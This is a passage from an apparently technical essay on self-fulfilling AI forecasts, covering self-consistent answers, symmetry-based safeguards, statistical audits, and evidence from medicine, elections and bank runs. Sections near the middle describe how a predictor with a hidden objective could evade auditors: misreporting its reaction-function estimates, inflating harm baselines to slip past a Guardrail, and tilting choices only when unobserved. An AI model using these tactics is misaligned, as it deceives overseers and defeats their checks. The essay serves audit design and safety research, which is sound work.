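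The work of checking every possible announcement grows quickly with the number of outcomes. If the newspaper prints whole percentages, a question with two outcomes has 101 possible announcements, one with three has 5,151, and one with five has about 4.6 million. With that many, an auditor could check only some of them and might miss self-consistent answers among the rest.

**The law of total probability.** The weighted average that a forecaster has to use before it has settled on a number also provides a test:

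Q(run) = Σ Q(answer = q) × Q(run | do(answer = q)), summed over all q.

This test compares the system's forecast of a run on the bank with its forecast of its own report. Suppose the system says that it is equally likely to print 0.1 or 0.9, and that the probability of a run would match whichever figure it printed. Its overall probability of a run should then be 0.5. If it gives 0.74 instead, its forecasts are inconsistent. Provided its estimates for the two announcements are right, 0.74 implies that it gives an 80 per cent chance to printing 0.9. An auditor can therefore learn what a system expects to be published, even if its direct answer to that question was different.

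The calculation gives a definite result only when there are two possible reports. With three, an estimate of 0.6 could mean that the system is certain it will print 0.6, or that it assigns a probability of 62.5 per cent to printing 0.9 and 37.5 per cent to printing 0.1. The law also doesn't constrain which report the system expects to print. If the system is certain it will print 0.9, the sum has one term and the test becomes the residual test again, which 0.9 passes.

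The exact law uses the probability of a run *given* that the newspaper prints q. This equals the probability under do(answer = q) only if the choice of announcement carries no other information about the bank. For example, suppose the bank is equally likely to be weak or sound, and the newspaper will find out which before it prints. It will then print 0.9 if the bank is weak and 0.1 if it is sound.

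| | Run after 0.1 | Run after 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak bank | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Sound bank | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Average, as under do(answer = q) | 0.175 | 0.775 |

The actual probability of a run is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5, but averaging the interventional estimates gives 0.5 × 0.775 + 0.5 × 0.175 = 0.475. A coherent system would therefore appear to be off by 2.5 percentage points. To avoid this, the auditor has to ask about weak and sound banks separately, or make sure that the choice of announcement doesn't depend on information about the bank that the Predictor lacks.

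## Whether a hidden preference among the answers could be detected

A sweep can show an auditor that 0.1 would have come true just as well as the 0.9 the newspaper printed, but not why the newspaper printed 0.9. A system that favours the bank's failure could have chosen 0.9, but so could one that harmlessly tends to pick high numbers or one that chooses at random. Without a declared rule, the auditor needs evidence from many choices. Bengio and colleagues describe a small world in which a system makes the same kind of choice repeatedly.

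### A walk that follows the forecast

In their Example 5.6, a marker starts at 0 on a line of whole numbers and moves one step up or down at a time. Before each step, the system announces a probability q that the marker will go up. If q is between 1/4 and 3/4, the marker goes up with probability q. A lower q has the same effect as 1/4, and a higher q has the same effect as 3/4. (The inequality in the paper's formula points the wrong way, which would make the probability 1 − q instead of q, but the text makes clear that the marker goes up with the announced probability in this range.) The reaction function therefore follows the diagonal from 1/4 to 3/4, and every forecast in that range is self-consistent.

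| What the system announces | Average position after 100 steps | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| always 1/2 | 0 | 10 |
| always 3/4 | 50 | 8.7 |
| 3/4 below 20, 1/2 at 20, 1/4 above 20 | about 20 | about 1.4 |

When the system always announces 3/4, each step adds 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2 on average and has a variance of 3/4, so 100 steps add 50 on average, with a standard deviation of √75. If it had always announced 1/2, the marker would get as far as 50 in about one run in 3.5 million. The system in the last row keeps the marker close to a target of 20. After 100 steps, the marker is within three steps of the target about 96 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when the system always announces 1/2.

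All three systems are perfectly calibrated, because three quarters of steps go up after an announcement of 3/4, and likewise for the other numbers. They also pass the negation check, as long as they assign the remaining probability to a step down. The system that always announces 3/4 even has a lower expected squared error than the one that causes no drift (0.1875 against 0.25), so an auditor who ranked forecasters by accuracy would put it first.

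### What symmetry rules out

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor *consequence-invariant* if relabelling the future does not change its answers. The relabelling must leave the past alone and exchange futures only with others that were equally probable under the prior. The idea is that a predictor with no preference about the future should treat two such futures alike.

In the walk, one can exchange up and down. Position z becomes −z, an announcement of q becomes 1 − q, and the random numbers behind each step flip too. If the prior gives the same probability to every announcement, it cannot tell the walk from its mirror image. A consequence-invariant predictor must then give a step up from z the same probability as a step down from −z. If b(z) is its announcement at z minus 1/2, this means that

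b(−z) = −b(z),

and in particular that b(0) = 0. A system that always announces 3/4 breaks this rule, since its b is 1/4 everywhere. So does the system that steers towards 20. It announces 3/4 at position 5 and also at −5, where the rule would require 1/4.

Bengio and colleagues point out the main gaps in this protection. It does not cover a target at the centre of the symmetry. A system that announces a probability of 1/4 when the marker is above 0 and 3/4 when it is below satisfies the equation and keeps the marker close to 0. The opposite policy also satisfies the equation, but it pushes the marker away from 0. After 100 steps the marker is about 51 steps away on average, and is equally likely to be above or below 0. If the marker were a share price, a system that preferred either stable or volatile prices could act on that preference and still be consequence-invariant.

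More symmetries give more protection. In the paper's next example, the marker moves around a ring, and a random offset applied after deployment makes every starting position equally likely. An invariant predictor then cannot drive the marker towards any particular position. On the line, each position has only one mirror image, so a system may pull towards 20 from one side if it pulls equally towards −20 from the other. The strength of the protection depends on how many of an outcome's symmetric counterparts the system's queries can express, which the paper doesn't analyse.

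The result also depends on the prior over the system's own reports. If the prior assigns probability 1 to the system always announcing 3/4, exchanging up and down no longer preserves the prior, so the equation does not apply. The honest posterior is then 3/4 at every step, and the marker drifts 50 steps, yet the predictor still counts as consequence-invariant. Bengio and colleagues conclude that any definition the honest posterior satisfies must depend on the prior. The newspaper that printed 0.9 because it expected itself to print 0.9 would therefore also count as consequence-invariant.

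Finally, the property is hard to test from outside. To prove a violation, a tester must find a relabelling that preserves the probabilities of everything else. Bengio and colleagues warn that, outside simple cases, such relabellings are deep symmetries of the whole world. Swapping "run" and "no run" does not work for the bank, because it turns the self-consistent answers 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 into 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, which belong to a different reaction function. A real predictor will also break the symmetry through ordinary errors, so the paper requires the training process to be invariant, not the trained network. Even a clear violation could therefore be an error unrelated to any preference.

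### How a record of choices could reveal a preference

Detection is easiest when the auditor knows both the declared selection rule and the reaction function. Suppose the rule is "print the lowest self-consistent answer" and the newspaper prints 0.9 for a bank whose reaction function also crosses the diagonal at 0.1. That single forecast proves a departure from the rule. It does not prove a preference, because a bug could have the same effect, but it gives the auditor a specific case to investigate.

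If the system is supposed to choose at random, a single choice cannot show whether it has a preference. Suppose it should print 0.1 and 0.9 equally often but chooses the outcome it favours 60 per cent of the time. With n choices, the standard error of the observed share is 0.5/√n. After 200 choices this is about 3.5 percentage points, so a tilt of ten points is 2.8 standard errors. An auditor who flags any deviation above two standard errors would detect it about four times in five. The number of choices required grows with the inverse square of the tilt, so detecting a 55:45 split as reliably takes 800 choices, and a 51:49 split takes 20,000.

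This calculation assumes that the auditor knows which outcome the system favours. If the system favours the failure of banks that compete with a certain lender, it may give high and low forecasts equally often over a mixed set of banks. The bias appears only when the auditor sorts the banks by whether they compete with that lender. If only one question in 50 concerns a competing bank, the auditor needs 10,000 questions to collect 200 relevant choices.

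An auditor can test many features, but doing so risks false alarms. Among 1,000 irrelevant features, about five would show a tilt of 2.8 standard errors by chance. Raising the threshold to about 4.1 standard errors keeps the chance of any false alarm near 5 per cent, and a 60:40 tilt then needs about 410 choices to reach it on average. For a million features, the same tilt needs only about 740 choices. Testing a long list of features is therefore practical, but it won't help if the right feature is missing from the list.

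*Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) shows that sorting questions by the right feature can reveal a hidden preference, at least in people. It looks for a preference about timing in forecasts from the platform Metaculus, using a theory to choose which questions to compare. A question such as "will this happen by 2030?" can resolve to yes early, but usually resolves to no only at the deadline. A forecaster who cares less about errors that come to light later therefore gains by reporting too high a probability. For example, someone who believes the probability is 0.3 and gives an error at the deadline 80 per cent of the weight of an early one would minimise the weighted squared error by reporting about 0.35. The study found the effect in every version of its statistical model. It also suggests that the effect would have been far larger if forecasters had cared only about their discounted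 error, since people also like to be honest.

For AI systems, a preference for predictable outcomes is the best candidate for such a theory, because training can create it. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Hudson and Treutlein imagine a question where forecasts of 80 per cent and 30 per cent for the same event would each prove accurate if reported. A system that maximises its expected score reports 80 per cent, but one that only reports its estimates truthfully needs another way to choose. A tester can therefore check whether a system's answers lie further from even odds than a fair choice would produce. In the bank run, though, 0.1 and 0.9 are equally far from even odds, so a preference for predictability can't explain a choice between them. The choice might depend on which outcome makes later questions easier, but Hudson and Treutlein say that current methods cannot evaluate whether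 a system ignores such effects.

### Telling a goal from a habit

A tilt in the answers may not reflect an aim. Bengio and colleagues suggest that intention can be recognised statistically, because it reliably produces an outcome that unaimed behaviour would almost never reach. A drift of 50 steps in 100 fits this description when compared with a fair walk. But a network whose answers are all slightly too high, or one that always outputs the largest number it can make come true, would produce the same drift without aiming at anything.

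The same example shows the limits of the argument that such systems are rare, an argument that also supports Bengio and colleagues' safety theorem. Bengio argued in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025) that predictors that bias their answers towards a goal occupy an exponentially small part of the space of predictors. He compares them with winning strategies in the board game Go, which random play would almost never find. In the walk, a system that picked 1/4 or 3/4 at random for each of 100 positions would pick 3/4 every time with probability about 10⁻³⁰. But a single tendency shared by all its answers would have the same effect, so the argument is much weaker against a simple lean than against goals that need many separate coincidences. The argument also concerns biased forecasts, whereas every forecast in the walk is correct.

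In the same talk, Bengio calls a system agentic if it achieves its goals robustly, despite chance and even opponents. This suggests a better test, disturbing the situation to see whether the system compensates. If the marker starts at 40 instead of 0, a system with a habit of saying 3/4 keeps saying it, while one that steers towards 20 switches to 1/4. For the bank, the tester can reverse the wording of the question. A system that favours the bank's failure then changes its number, while one with a habit of picking high numbers doesn't. Some harmless rules also switch answers, so compensation is necessary but not sufficient evidence of a goal.

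A tester could also use mirrored scenarios, such as two invented banks, North and South, with identical accounts and depositors, so that a forecast of either 0.1 or 0.9 would come true for each. If the system gives 0.9 for North and 0.1 for South, the tester swaps the names and everything else that distinguishes the banks. A system that still gives North 0.9 is responding to the label. It may only be breaking ties alphabetically, so the tester needs several pairs with different names to see whether the choices follow any recognisable interest.

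This test has the same gap as the centre of the walk. A system that favours the failure of every bank gives 0.9 for both North and South, and swapping the names changes nothing, so the test misses this preference. Real banks are also harder to mirror than invented ones, because a real name carries information about the bank. Finally, the system has to believe that depositors will read its answers, or the tester has to set the announcements by intervention. When nobody reads the answers, as in a laboratory, the correct answer is just the baseline.

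Reading the system's explanations is unlikely to help much. In the Scientist AI design, the Explainer proposes plain-language statements that support a prediction, and the Predictor assigns each a probability. Bengio and colleagues expect a false rationale to conflict with the system's other probabilities, and training penalises such conflicts. They accept that beliefs the network cannot put into words might escape this check. But equally sound rationales support 0.9 and 0.1, and neither needs a false statement. The rationale for 0.9 could say that depositors will read the forecast, that many will queue, and that the queue will frighten others, all of which would be true once the newspaper prints 0.9.

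### When the system expects an audit

So far the system has chosen without regard to what an observer could infer from its choices. *The Empirical Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice* (2014) studies people who care about what their choices reveal. In its example, Alice chooses among political blogs and avoids one because of what reading it would suggest about her. She may then realise that her choices look irrational and that an observer could infer she has something to hide, so she may also start trying to conceal that she is hiding something.

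A capable system with a hidden preference could do something similar. It could choose fairly between 0.1 and 0.9 for hundreds of small banks, and print 0.9 for the one bank whose failure it prefers. If the declared rule is a coin toss, that forecast had a probability of one half, so no statistical test can distinguish it from chance.

The remedy is to have separate code draw the random number and record it, so that anyone can repeat the draw and check which answer it should have selected. A single deviation is then enough for detection again. The audited Scaffold and the set rule proposed by Heitzig go further and leave the network no choice among the answers. Heitzig describes a selection rule inside the system as a lever that the system could learn to pull, and moving the rule outside removes that lever. The network can still influence the result through the numbers it supplies.

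### Hiding in the reaction function

A hidden objective could influence which self-consistent answer a system chooses without being noticed. The choice is fairly easy to check if the rule for choosing is declared, any random draw is made outside the system, and the reaction function (how the outcome responds to the forecast) is known. Usually, though, the reaction function is known only from the system's own estimates, which the system can misreport.

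A false estimate can appear to add a self-consistent answer or remove one, and adding one is riskier for the system. Suppose the system reports that, in the bank-run example, announcing a probability of 0.5 would make the probability of a run 0.5. If the Scaffold accepts this and prints 0.5, the actual probability is 0.476, so the forecast is 2.4 percentage points too high. With about 3,500 comparable banks, the error would be detectable at 2.8 standard errors.

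Removing an answer leaves no such trace. An overstatement of up to about 5.5 points between 0.1 and 0.6 leaves the Scaffold with 0.9 as its only answer. The newspaper never makes the announcements that are overstated, so the record stays perfect.

The distortion can be much smaller if the Scaffold searches carelessly. Suppose it checks the 255 announcements with eight binary digits and keeps those whose estimated residual is below 0.002. Near 0.1, only 25/256 and 26/256 qualify. The system can remove both by raising its estimate for one and lowering its estimate for the other, each by about a tenth of a percentage point. An error that small would take hundreds of thousands of releases to detect. A Scaffold that looks for places where the estimated curve crosses the diagonal would still find the crossing, because the curve would still be above the diagonal at 25/256 and below it at 26/256.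 The system would then need the larger and broader distortion.

Hudson's hospital faced the same difficulty, since it never saw what would have happened under the option it rejected. Research on *decision markets* offers a remedy. In these markets, traders forecast the results of several options and an organisation uses the forecasts to choose one. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that a rule that chooses at random can reward truthful reports if every option has some chance of being chosen, even if the best-looking option is chosen nearly every time. Forecasters do not need to know the exact chances, as long as they trust that none is zero.

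For the newspaper, this means occasionally printing a number that the selection rule would not have chosen. If it prints 0.3, the true probability of a run is 0.246, but a system that wants to remove the lower answers has to claim that the probability is above 0.3. Exposing that false claim takes nearly 600 comparable banks that receive a forecast of 0.3. If the newspaper uses one forecast in a hundred for such tests and always tests 0.3, it needs about 58,000 forecasts in total. In each test, it also prints a number it knows is slightly wrong, which may change what happens to a real bank.

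According to *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023), the main drawback of random rules is that the organisation must sometimes take an option it expects to be worse. The paper proposes asking instead for forecasts of proxies, which are quantities that one can observe whichever option the organisation takes. A newspaper might ask the system to forecast what depositors in a survey will say they would do after reading a forecast of 0.3, and then carry out the survey. That would test part of the reaction function without printing 0.3. However, depositors may not do what they say they would, so a system could be accurate about the survey and still misreport their behaviour.

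Scoring may also fail to deter the lie even when it can expose it. According to *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), earlier work on this problem assumed that experts have no stake in the decision, although in practice they often do. An expert with a large enough stake can accept a worse score to get the decision they want. Occasional tests are therefore more useful for detecting a hidden objective than for removing the incentive to pursue it.

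### Hiding in harm estimates and ordinary forecasts

The system could also leave the reaction function alone and bias its estimates of harm. If the true baseline is 0.3 and the threshold is 1, the Guardrail blocks an announcement of 0.9. The system can hardly understate the probability of a run after the announcement, because its forecast already gives that as 0.9. But it can overstate how likely a run was without the announcement. If it puts this baseline slightly above 0.77, the apparent increase in log-odds falls below 1 and the Guardrail allows the forecast.

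A newspaper that prints a forecast for every bank would not notice the lie, because it never observes the baseline. A lottery that withholds a few forecasts would expose the lie quickly, since among ten comparable banks the claim implies about eight runs and the true baseline implies three. The lie is harder to detect if the harm is remote. If the designers have defined harm as depositors losing their savings within five years, even withholding a forecast reveals nothing until the five years are over. *Time preference effects in forecasting* had to leave out most long-term Metaculus forecasts for the same reason, as nobody could yet verify the events.

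Ordinary forecasts affect what readers do but not the event being forecast. The truth is independent of what the system says, and each outcome tests the forecast. If the system adds two percentage points to forecasts near even odds, about 5,000 outcomes are enough to reveal the bias at 2.8 standard errors. If it adds ten points, 200 are enough, the same number as for a 60:40 tilt between self-consistent answers. However, an auditor of ordinary forecasts has to wait for the outcomes, whereas a choice between 0.1 and 0.9 is visible as soon as the newspaper prints it.

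A more careful system could steer readers without any average error. In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, Jain and Perchet (2024) study an expert who knows the true probabilities and wants to influence a decision-maker, but must pass a calibration test. They show that in the long run the expert can depart from truthful forecasts only by merging them into vaguer ones. In their weather example, the true chance of rain is 80 per cent after a rainy day and 20 per cent after a dry one. Forecasts of 60 and 40 per cent can pass the test if the expert mixes the two kinds of day in the right proportions, but forecasts of 100 and 0 per cent fail.

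Suppose a financial analyst earns a commission whenever an investor buys an asset, and the investor buys if the analyst forecasts at least a 60 per cent chance that it will do well. The true probability is 80 per cent on half of all days and 20 per cent on the rest. An honest analyst earns a commission on half the days. If the analyst instead says 60 per cent on all the 80 per cent days and half of the 20 per cent days, and 20 per cent on the remaining days, the forecasts stay calibrated and the investor buys on three quarters of the days.

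This makes the analyst's forecasts less accurate, raising the expected squared error from 0.16 to 0.22. Anyone who can tell good days from bad can also split the 60 per cent forecasts into two groups and find success rates of 80 and 20 per cent. A system loses no accuracy by choosing between self-consistent answers. In the walk, it moves the marker 50 steps while giving the exact probability of every step, so splitting its forecasts by position reveals no error.

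The table compares these hiding places. The last column shows how many comparable cases are needed for the discrepancy to reach 2.8 standard errors on average, except in the rows for the declared rule and the baseline.

| Where the preference acts | Error in the printed forecasts | What exposes it | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice against a declared rule | none | comparing the choice with the rule, if the reaction function is known | 1 |
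| Choice that should be random, tilted 60:40 | none | sorting choices by the right feature | 200 |
| Removing the lower answers in the bank run | none | deliberately printing 0.3 | nearly 600 |
| Adding a false answer at 0.5 | 2.4 points | outcomes | about 3,500 |
| Inflating the baseline from 0.3 to 0.77 | none | withholding forecasts | fewer than 10 |
| Adding 2 points to ordinary forecasts near 50 per cent | 2 points | outcomes | about 5,000 |

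Some of the tests happen only if somebody arranges them, so the smallest numbers in the last column do not mark the most exposed routes. A newspaper routinely collects outcomes for its printed forecasts, so a system that shades ordinary forecasts is always being tested, though slowly. Exposing an inflated baseline would take fewer than ten withheld forecasts, but a newspaper that withholds none will never expose it. Removing an answer would also go undetected without a deliberate experiment, because the system would be lying about events that only such an experiment can bring about. This seems the best way to hide a preference once the choice itself has moved into audited code.

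A designer can also plan tests of the reaction function without a theory of the system's hidden objective, because a false value is an error whatever that objective is. Testing whether the choice among answers is random does require such a theory, or at least a list of features that includes the right one. An auditor with a limited budget would therefore do better to fix the selection rule outside the network and use the experiments to test the estimates it relies on.

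None of these counts helps with a question that arises only once. If the failure of one very large bank would start a financial crisis, the auditor doesn't have 600 comparable banks to experiment on or a long record of similar choices. The auditor can check whether the selection code followed its rule, but has to take the reaction function largely on trust.

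## Whether real forecasts have several self-consistent values

A hidden objective can act through the choice among self-consistent answers only where a real audience reacts strongly enough to create several of them. Forecasts influence outcomes in medicine, politics and finance, and researchers have measured some of these effects, but it is much easier to find that a forecast has influence than that it has several self-consistent values. If an experiment finds that raising the announced probability from 0.1 to 0.9 makes the event ten percentage points more likely, the forecast influences the outcome, but 0.1 and 0.9 can't both be self-consistent, since that would take a rise of eighty points. Two self-consistent values could still lie close together if the event's probability rises steeply over a short range of announcements, which an average effect would hide.

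### Prognoses that decide treatment

A doctor who gives up on a patient because of a forecast can make the forecast come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) analyses how this can happen without worsening the model's measured performance. In the paper's setting, doctors used to treat either every patient or none. A new model uses a feature that the old practice ignored, and doctors now treat only patients whose predicted probability is above a cut-off.

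Their example is radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. To spare some patients the side effects, a medical centre restricts the therapy to those whom the model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they do not get the therapy, but their tumours also respond better to radiation. The centre therefore withholds treatment from the patients who would have gained most.

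The survival rates below are invented, with equal numbers of each kind of patient and a cut-off of 50 per cent.

| | Everyone gets the therapy | Nobody gets it | Doctors follow the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 60% | 55% | 60% |
| Fast-growing tumour | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| All patients | 50% | 37.5% | 40% |

Hospitals often judge such a model by its *AUC*, the chance that it gave a randomly chosen survivor a higher predicted survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. In this example, the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 once doctors follow the model. Half of the patients with fast-growing tumours who would otherwise have survived now die, which makes survivors easier to tell apart from patients who died.

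Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment. They prove that this always happens when doctors treat the patients with the best prospects and the treatment helps everyone. Such a model does harm if doctors used to treat everybody, because some patients lose a useful therapy, but it helps if they used to treat nobody, because some patients gain one. The AUC rises in both cases. It can also fall when a model helps, for instance because doctors start treating high-risk patients and fewer of them fall ill. In simulations with ordinary treatment effects, some harmful models had a rising AUC. They used no patient data, so we can't infer from their results how common such models are.

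A calibration check would reveal the problem in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicted 40 per cent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20 per cent survived. More generally, the paper proves that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, it has not changed any treatment that affects outcomes. But if the centre refits the model to correct the error, the new model predicts 20 per cent, doctors withhold the therapy, and 20 per cent survive. The forecast is then accurate, but patients are still harmed by losing the therapy.

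Only the 20 per cent forecast is self-consistent for these patients, because a forecast of 40 per cent also falls below the cut-off and leads to 20 per cent survival. If the centre lowered the cut-off to 30 per cent, a forecast of either 20 or 40 per cent would come true. In general, a simple cut-off creates two self-consistent forecasts exactly when it lies between the survival rates with and without treatment. The reaction function jumps upwards at the cut-off, so its slope there is effectively infinite.

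Life support is the starkest case. Suppose a patient has a 30 per cent chance of surviving with continued care and no chance without it, and doctors withdraw care when the forecast is 5 per cent or less. Forecasts of 30 per cent and zero are then both self-consistent. If a model forecasts zero, doctors withdraw care, the patient dies, and the forecast is scored as correct in every later accuracy check.

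Real doctors don't follow forecasts so mechanically. Suppose one doctor in five continues care whatever the model predicts. After a forecast of zero, 6 per cent of such patients survive, which is above the cut-off, so no forecast low enough to trigger withdrawal is self-consistent. A low forecast can be self-consistent only if at least five doctors in six withdraw care when the forecast is below the cut-off. If only four in five do, there is just one self-consistent forecast, but a forecast of zero still cuts these patients' chance of survival from 30 to 6 per cent.

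Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing such models by randomly giving only some care-givers access to the model, then comparing how the two groups' patients fare. That trial would expose the harm whether there is one self-consistent forecast or two. It would not by itself show how many such forecasts there are, because it compares having the model with not having it, rather than the effects of different forecasts.

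### Election forecasts

An election forecast usually states the probability that a candidate will win, and in a close race a small shift in the vote can change that probability considerably. The American Association for Public Opinion Research's *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling Report Executive Summary* (2025) found that polls in the last two weeks of the 2024 campaign missed the margin between the two parties by 3.3 percentage points on average. If such errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 4.1 points. In a tied race, gaining one point of margin would then raise a candidate's chance of winning by nearly ten percentage points.

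The slope of the reaction function therefore exceeds 1 if adding ten points to the published probability adds slightly more than one point to the margin. The margin grows by a point if only one voter in 200 switches to the candidate whose chances have risen. Larger polling errors raise the required gain, to about 1.6 points for the average miss of 5.2 points that AAPOR reports for 2016. Forecasts made months ahead are less certain still, so voters would have to react more strongly to them.

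*Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) reports the best-known experiments on this. In a survey of 4,151 Americans, it described the same hypothetical Senate race by either the candidate's expected share of the vote or the probability of winning. People who read that the candidate would get 55 per cent of the vote expected a vote share of 56.5 per cent. Those who read the equivalent probability, an 87 per cent chance of winning, expected a vote share of 64.6 per cent.

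To see whether such impressions change behaviour, Westwood and colleagues had 1,171 people play a game for money. Each player was on a team and could pay one dollar to vote for it. Players gained two dollars if their team won and lost two if it didn't. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw a projected vote share and a probability of winning. Compared with when the teams had equal chances, voting was 3.4 percentage points lower when one team's probability of winning was 70 per cent and 6.9 points lower when it was 90 per cent. The projected vote share had no detectable effect.

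The number of self-consistent forecasts depends on which side's supporters stay at home. Westwood and colleagues found no evidence that the effect differed between the team that was ahead and the one behind. If both sides lose voters equally, the margin hardly moves and the reaction function is nearly flat. However, Westwood and colleagues suspect that forecasts may have made Hillary Clinton's supporters complacent in 2016. Complacency among the leader's supporters would make the forecast self-defeating. The reaction function would then slope downward, which allows at most one self-consistent forecast.

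The forecast could have several self-consistent values only if it discouraged the trailing side's voters more than the leader's. Suppose both sides start with 65 per cent turnout and polls are as accurate as in 2024. The slope at an even forecast then exceeds 1 if each extra 20 points of forecast lowers the trailing side's turnout by about 2.7 points more than the leader's. The effect in the game would be large enough if it fell entirely on the trailing side. In a tied race, forecasts of about 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 would then each be self-consistent. With polling errors as large as in 2016, the slope would reach only 0.8, and 0.5 would be the only self-consistent forecast.

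The experiment showed no sign of such a one-sided effect, but it was too small to rule one out. Detecting the required shift in votes between people who see a 50 per cent forecast and people who see a 90 per cent one would take roughly 9,000 people in each group.

Political scientists also disagree about whether the turnout effect carries over to real elections. The statistician Andrew Gelman reviews the dispute in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020). The forecaster Nate Silver argued that the survey by Westwood and colleagues showed that people are underconfident after reading a probability, but Gelman saw no evidence for this. Oleg Urminsky, who ran similar studies with Lucy Shen, found no significant effect on the voting intentions of 854 people. He added that people misread forecasts least when the race is close, which is when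 a few votes matter most. On the other side, 93 per cent of respondents in the Westwood survey said they would vote, which left little room for a forecast to change their answers. Gelman is sceptical that such small causes have large effects, but he thinks the null results are too noisy to settle the dispute.

A reader of the post proposed that forecasters should allow for the effect of publishing their forecast. Another replied that the probability of winning would then have no unique value, because several forecasts would be valid. That is right only if the probability of winning responds steeply enough to the published forecast at some point. With the symmetric effect found in the game, an honest forecaster who allowed for publication would still have only one valid forecast.

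Voters react more strongly when they learn of nearly final results. Until 2005, some French overseas territories voted after exit polls from the mainland had come out. France then moved their vote to the day before the mainland's. *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) compares the same places with and without the information, and estimates that knowing the exit polls cut turnout by about 11 percentage points and made those who still voted more likely to choose the expected winner. *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* reports a smaller fall in turnout, of 3 to 4 points, after Belgian and Swiss media published exit polls during the run-off.

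The preference for the winner raises the slope. In the example with 65 per cent turnout, going from an even forecast to near certainty would have to reduce the losing side's turnout by about seven points more than the winner's. An overall fall of 11 points could include a gap that large, especially if some voters also switched sides. But these voters had information based on votes already cast, and had good reason to believe it. A forecast in October gives voters much weaker grounds for concluding that the race is over.

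Elections with more than two candidates are a clearer case where several forecasts could each be self-consistent. In a reply to a reader, *About those claims that the election forecasts hurt the Democrats in November* (2021) argues that polls can influence votes in a crowded primary, where candidates are similar and party labels don't help voters choose, but much less in a two-party general election.

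Forsythe, Myerson and colleagues (1993), in *An Experiment on Coordination in Multi-Candidate Elections*, held laboratory elections in which more than one forecast could come true. They paid participants according to who won. A majority preferred two of the candidates to a third but disagreed about which of the two was better, so the third would win if everyone voted for their favourite. If a poll puts one of the majority's candidates ahead, supporters of the other have a reason to switch to that candidate. A forecast that either of these two will win can therefore come true.

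Polls helped these voters avoid the third candidate. The winner was usually whichever of the majority's two candidates was listed first on the poll and the ballot paper, although the two often took turns winning when the same election was repeated. The order of the names therefore worked as a selection rule, even though nobody had a preference about the result.

### Bank runs and government debt

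Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig's 1983 model of bank runs, now standard in economics, has two self-consistent outcomes. A bank lets depositors withdraw at any time but invests their money in assets that lose value if it sells them early. Suppose 100 people have each deposited a dollar. The investments will be worth enough to pay each of them $1.50 next year, but would sell for only $80 today. If the others wait, a depositor does better by waiting too. If the others withdraw, the money runs out after 80 people, so each depositor wants to be near the front of the queue. Whichever outcome depositors expect is the one that happens. Full deposit insurance prevents the run, because insured depositors don't lose money by withdrawing late.

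Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin argued in 1998 that this multiplicity depends on the unrealistic assumption that everybody knows exactly how strong the bank is and knows that everybody else knows. *Crises and Prices* (Angeletos and Werning, 2006) presents a version of their argument that also fits a bank. Let θ be the share of depositors whose withdrawals the bank can survive. If θ is between 0 and 1 and everyone knows it, a run and no run are both possible.

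Now suppose each depositor has only a private, slightly inaccurate estimate of θ. Those with very low estimates withdraw whatever they think others will do. Depositors with slightly higher estimates know that a number of others probably have very low ones and will withdraw, so they withdraw too, and the same reasoning then applies to people with estimates slightly higher still. Similar reasoning runs down from depositors with very high estimates, who stay. When the private estimates are accurate enough, the two chains of reasoning meet at a single level of θ, below which the bank fails and above which it survives.

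A forecast that everyone reads can undo this, because it tells depositors something about what the others believe. Angeletos and Werning let depositors see a public estimate of θ besides their private ones. If private errors have standard deviation σ_x and the public error has standard deviation σ_z, there is a single equilibrium for every public estimate exactly when

σ_x ≤ √(2π) × σ_z².

If depositors' private estimates of θ are typically off by 0.1, a public estimate makes two outcomes possible again once its error is below about 0.2. If private estimates are typically off by only 0.01, the public estimate's error must be below about 0.063. A public estimate can therefore make two outcomes possible again even when it is several times less accurate than each depositor's private estimate.

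Angeletos and Werning's main result concerns public information that comes from the depositors themselves, such as a market price that reflects what many traders privately believe. Better private information then makes the price more accurate too. In their basic model, this effect is strong enough that multiple equilibria are certain to exist when the noise is small. A forecasting system that learns from prices or from customers' behaviour would plausibly have the same effect.

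In these models, a run may or may not follow the same public estimate of the bank's strength. The forecast determines which happens only if depositors use it as a cue for what others will do, so the published probability of a run need not have several self-consistent values.

Arifovic and Jiang (2014), in *Do Sunspots Matter*, tested whether a forecast with no information in it could affect bank runs in the laboratory. Participants saw a random announcement that predicted how many depositors would withdraw. In theory, they could have followed it in all three versions of the game, but they responded strongly only in the version where it was hardest to guess what the others would do. Such a forecast can therefore determine whether a run happens, but not in every game that has two equilibria in theory.

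Many other financial forecasts do less to bring about what they predict, or work against it. If a famous investor recommends a share, others may buy it and push up its price, but the price will tend to fall back unless the company's profits rise too. A warning that an industry is overvalued can drive investors out and so improve returns for those who stay.

Government debt is different because a bad forecast directly raises the interest rate the borrower pays. A credit rating is in effect a published forecast of default, and the higher interest that can follow a downgrade worsens a government's finances, which may justify another downgrade. Gärtner and Griesbach (2017), in *Rating Agencies, Self-Fulfilling Prophecy and Multiple Equilibria*, used data from 25 wealthy countries between 1999 and 2011 to estimate how ratings affect interest rates and how interest rates affect ratings. They found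 that the effect of ratings on interest rates grows as ratings fall, and that it is strong enough to permit several equilibria. One is stable, with excellent ratings and low interest. Another is an unstable threshold beyond which a country slides towards insolvency. They advise governments to stay well within the A grades.

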